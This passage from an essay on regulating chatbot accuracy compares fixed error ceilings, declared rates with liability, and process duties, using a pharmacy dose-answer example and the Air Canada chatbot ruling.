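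The pharmacy also needs to decide in advance when to switch a function off. The ceiling allows some errors, so a single one shouldn't automatically lead the pharmacy to withdraw the chatbot. At 30,000 dose answers a month, a chatbot exactly at the ceiling would state a wrong maximum daily dose 0.2 times a month on average, and the chance of two or more in a month is about 1.8 percent. The pharmacy could therefore investigate after one wrong maximum and suspend dose answers after two in a month. If the investigation finds that the chatbot would give the next customer the same wrong dose, the pharmacy should suspend dose answers without waiting for a second error.

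### Fixed numbers, liability or process

A ceiling set by a regulator gives every customer the same protection, and the regulator can enforce it before anyone gets hurt. It also means a small pharmacy doesn't have to judge a much larger company's technical claims. Participants in the British workshop wanted thresholds of this kind.

Nobody can yet justify a particular number. With tenfold uncertainty in each input, the wrong-dose ceiling could reasonably be anywhere from one in 26 million to one in 900. A ceiling that is too strict takes a useful service away from people who have no alternative, while one that is too loose gives companies an official excuse for their errors. The Chinese test also shows that a pass rate means little unless the regulator controls the mix of questions.

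With declared rates, the company that knows most about the system makes the estimate. Buyers can compare the declarations, and courts can make the company pay if its figure was false or its chatbot hurt someone. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) mentions a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, so the company that deployed the chatbot had to pay for the error.

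That passenger had a written record and a refusal from the airline. Someone who suffers liver damage after a chatbot gives her the wrong dose may never connect the two. If she does, she still has to show that she followed the answer and would otherwise have taken a safe dose. If one victim in 50 wins compensation, the company pays for about 2 percent of the harm and has little financial reason to prevent the rest. A maker can also protect itself by declaring a high error rate that it is sure to meet. Even where errors are easy to prove, as with invented citations, court sanctions haven't stopped them.

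Process duties require a company to assess hazards, test, monitor and correct, without requiring a particular error rate. They suit failures that nobody can count, and aviation uses development assurance for software for the same reason. But a company can complete every step and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. Decades of safe flights are evidence that aviation's process works, while language models have no comparable record. China's general accuracy duty shows how little such a rule may require, since the assessment covers whether a company has measures to reduce errors, not whether errors fall.

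Li and colleagues object to centering regulation on accuracy in any of these forms. They argue that the EU's rules reward surface correctness, while the patchwork of American rules is more flexible but lacks coherent safeguards. They would add requirements such as showing users how uncertain an answer is. That could help a customer decide whether to phone the pharmacist, but it would be a poor substitute for a limit on wrong doses, because a model can express high confidence in a wrong answer.

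The best choice probably depends on whether anyone can count the failure and whether its victims would notice it. A regulator can set a numerical limit for wrong maximum doses, because each answer can be checked against an official database. For false facts in a tutoring tool, a declared rate that outside testers can check may be enough, since schools can compare products and most of the errors do little lasting harm. Advice about symptoms can't be checked against a set of correct answers, and the people it hurts may never learn why, so the regulator has to rely on process requirements or forbid the function.
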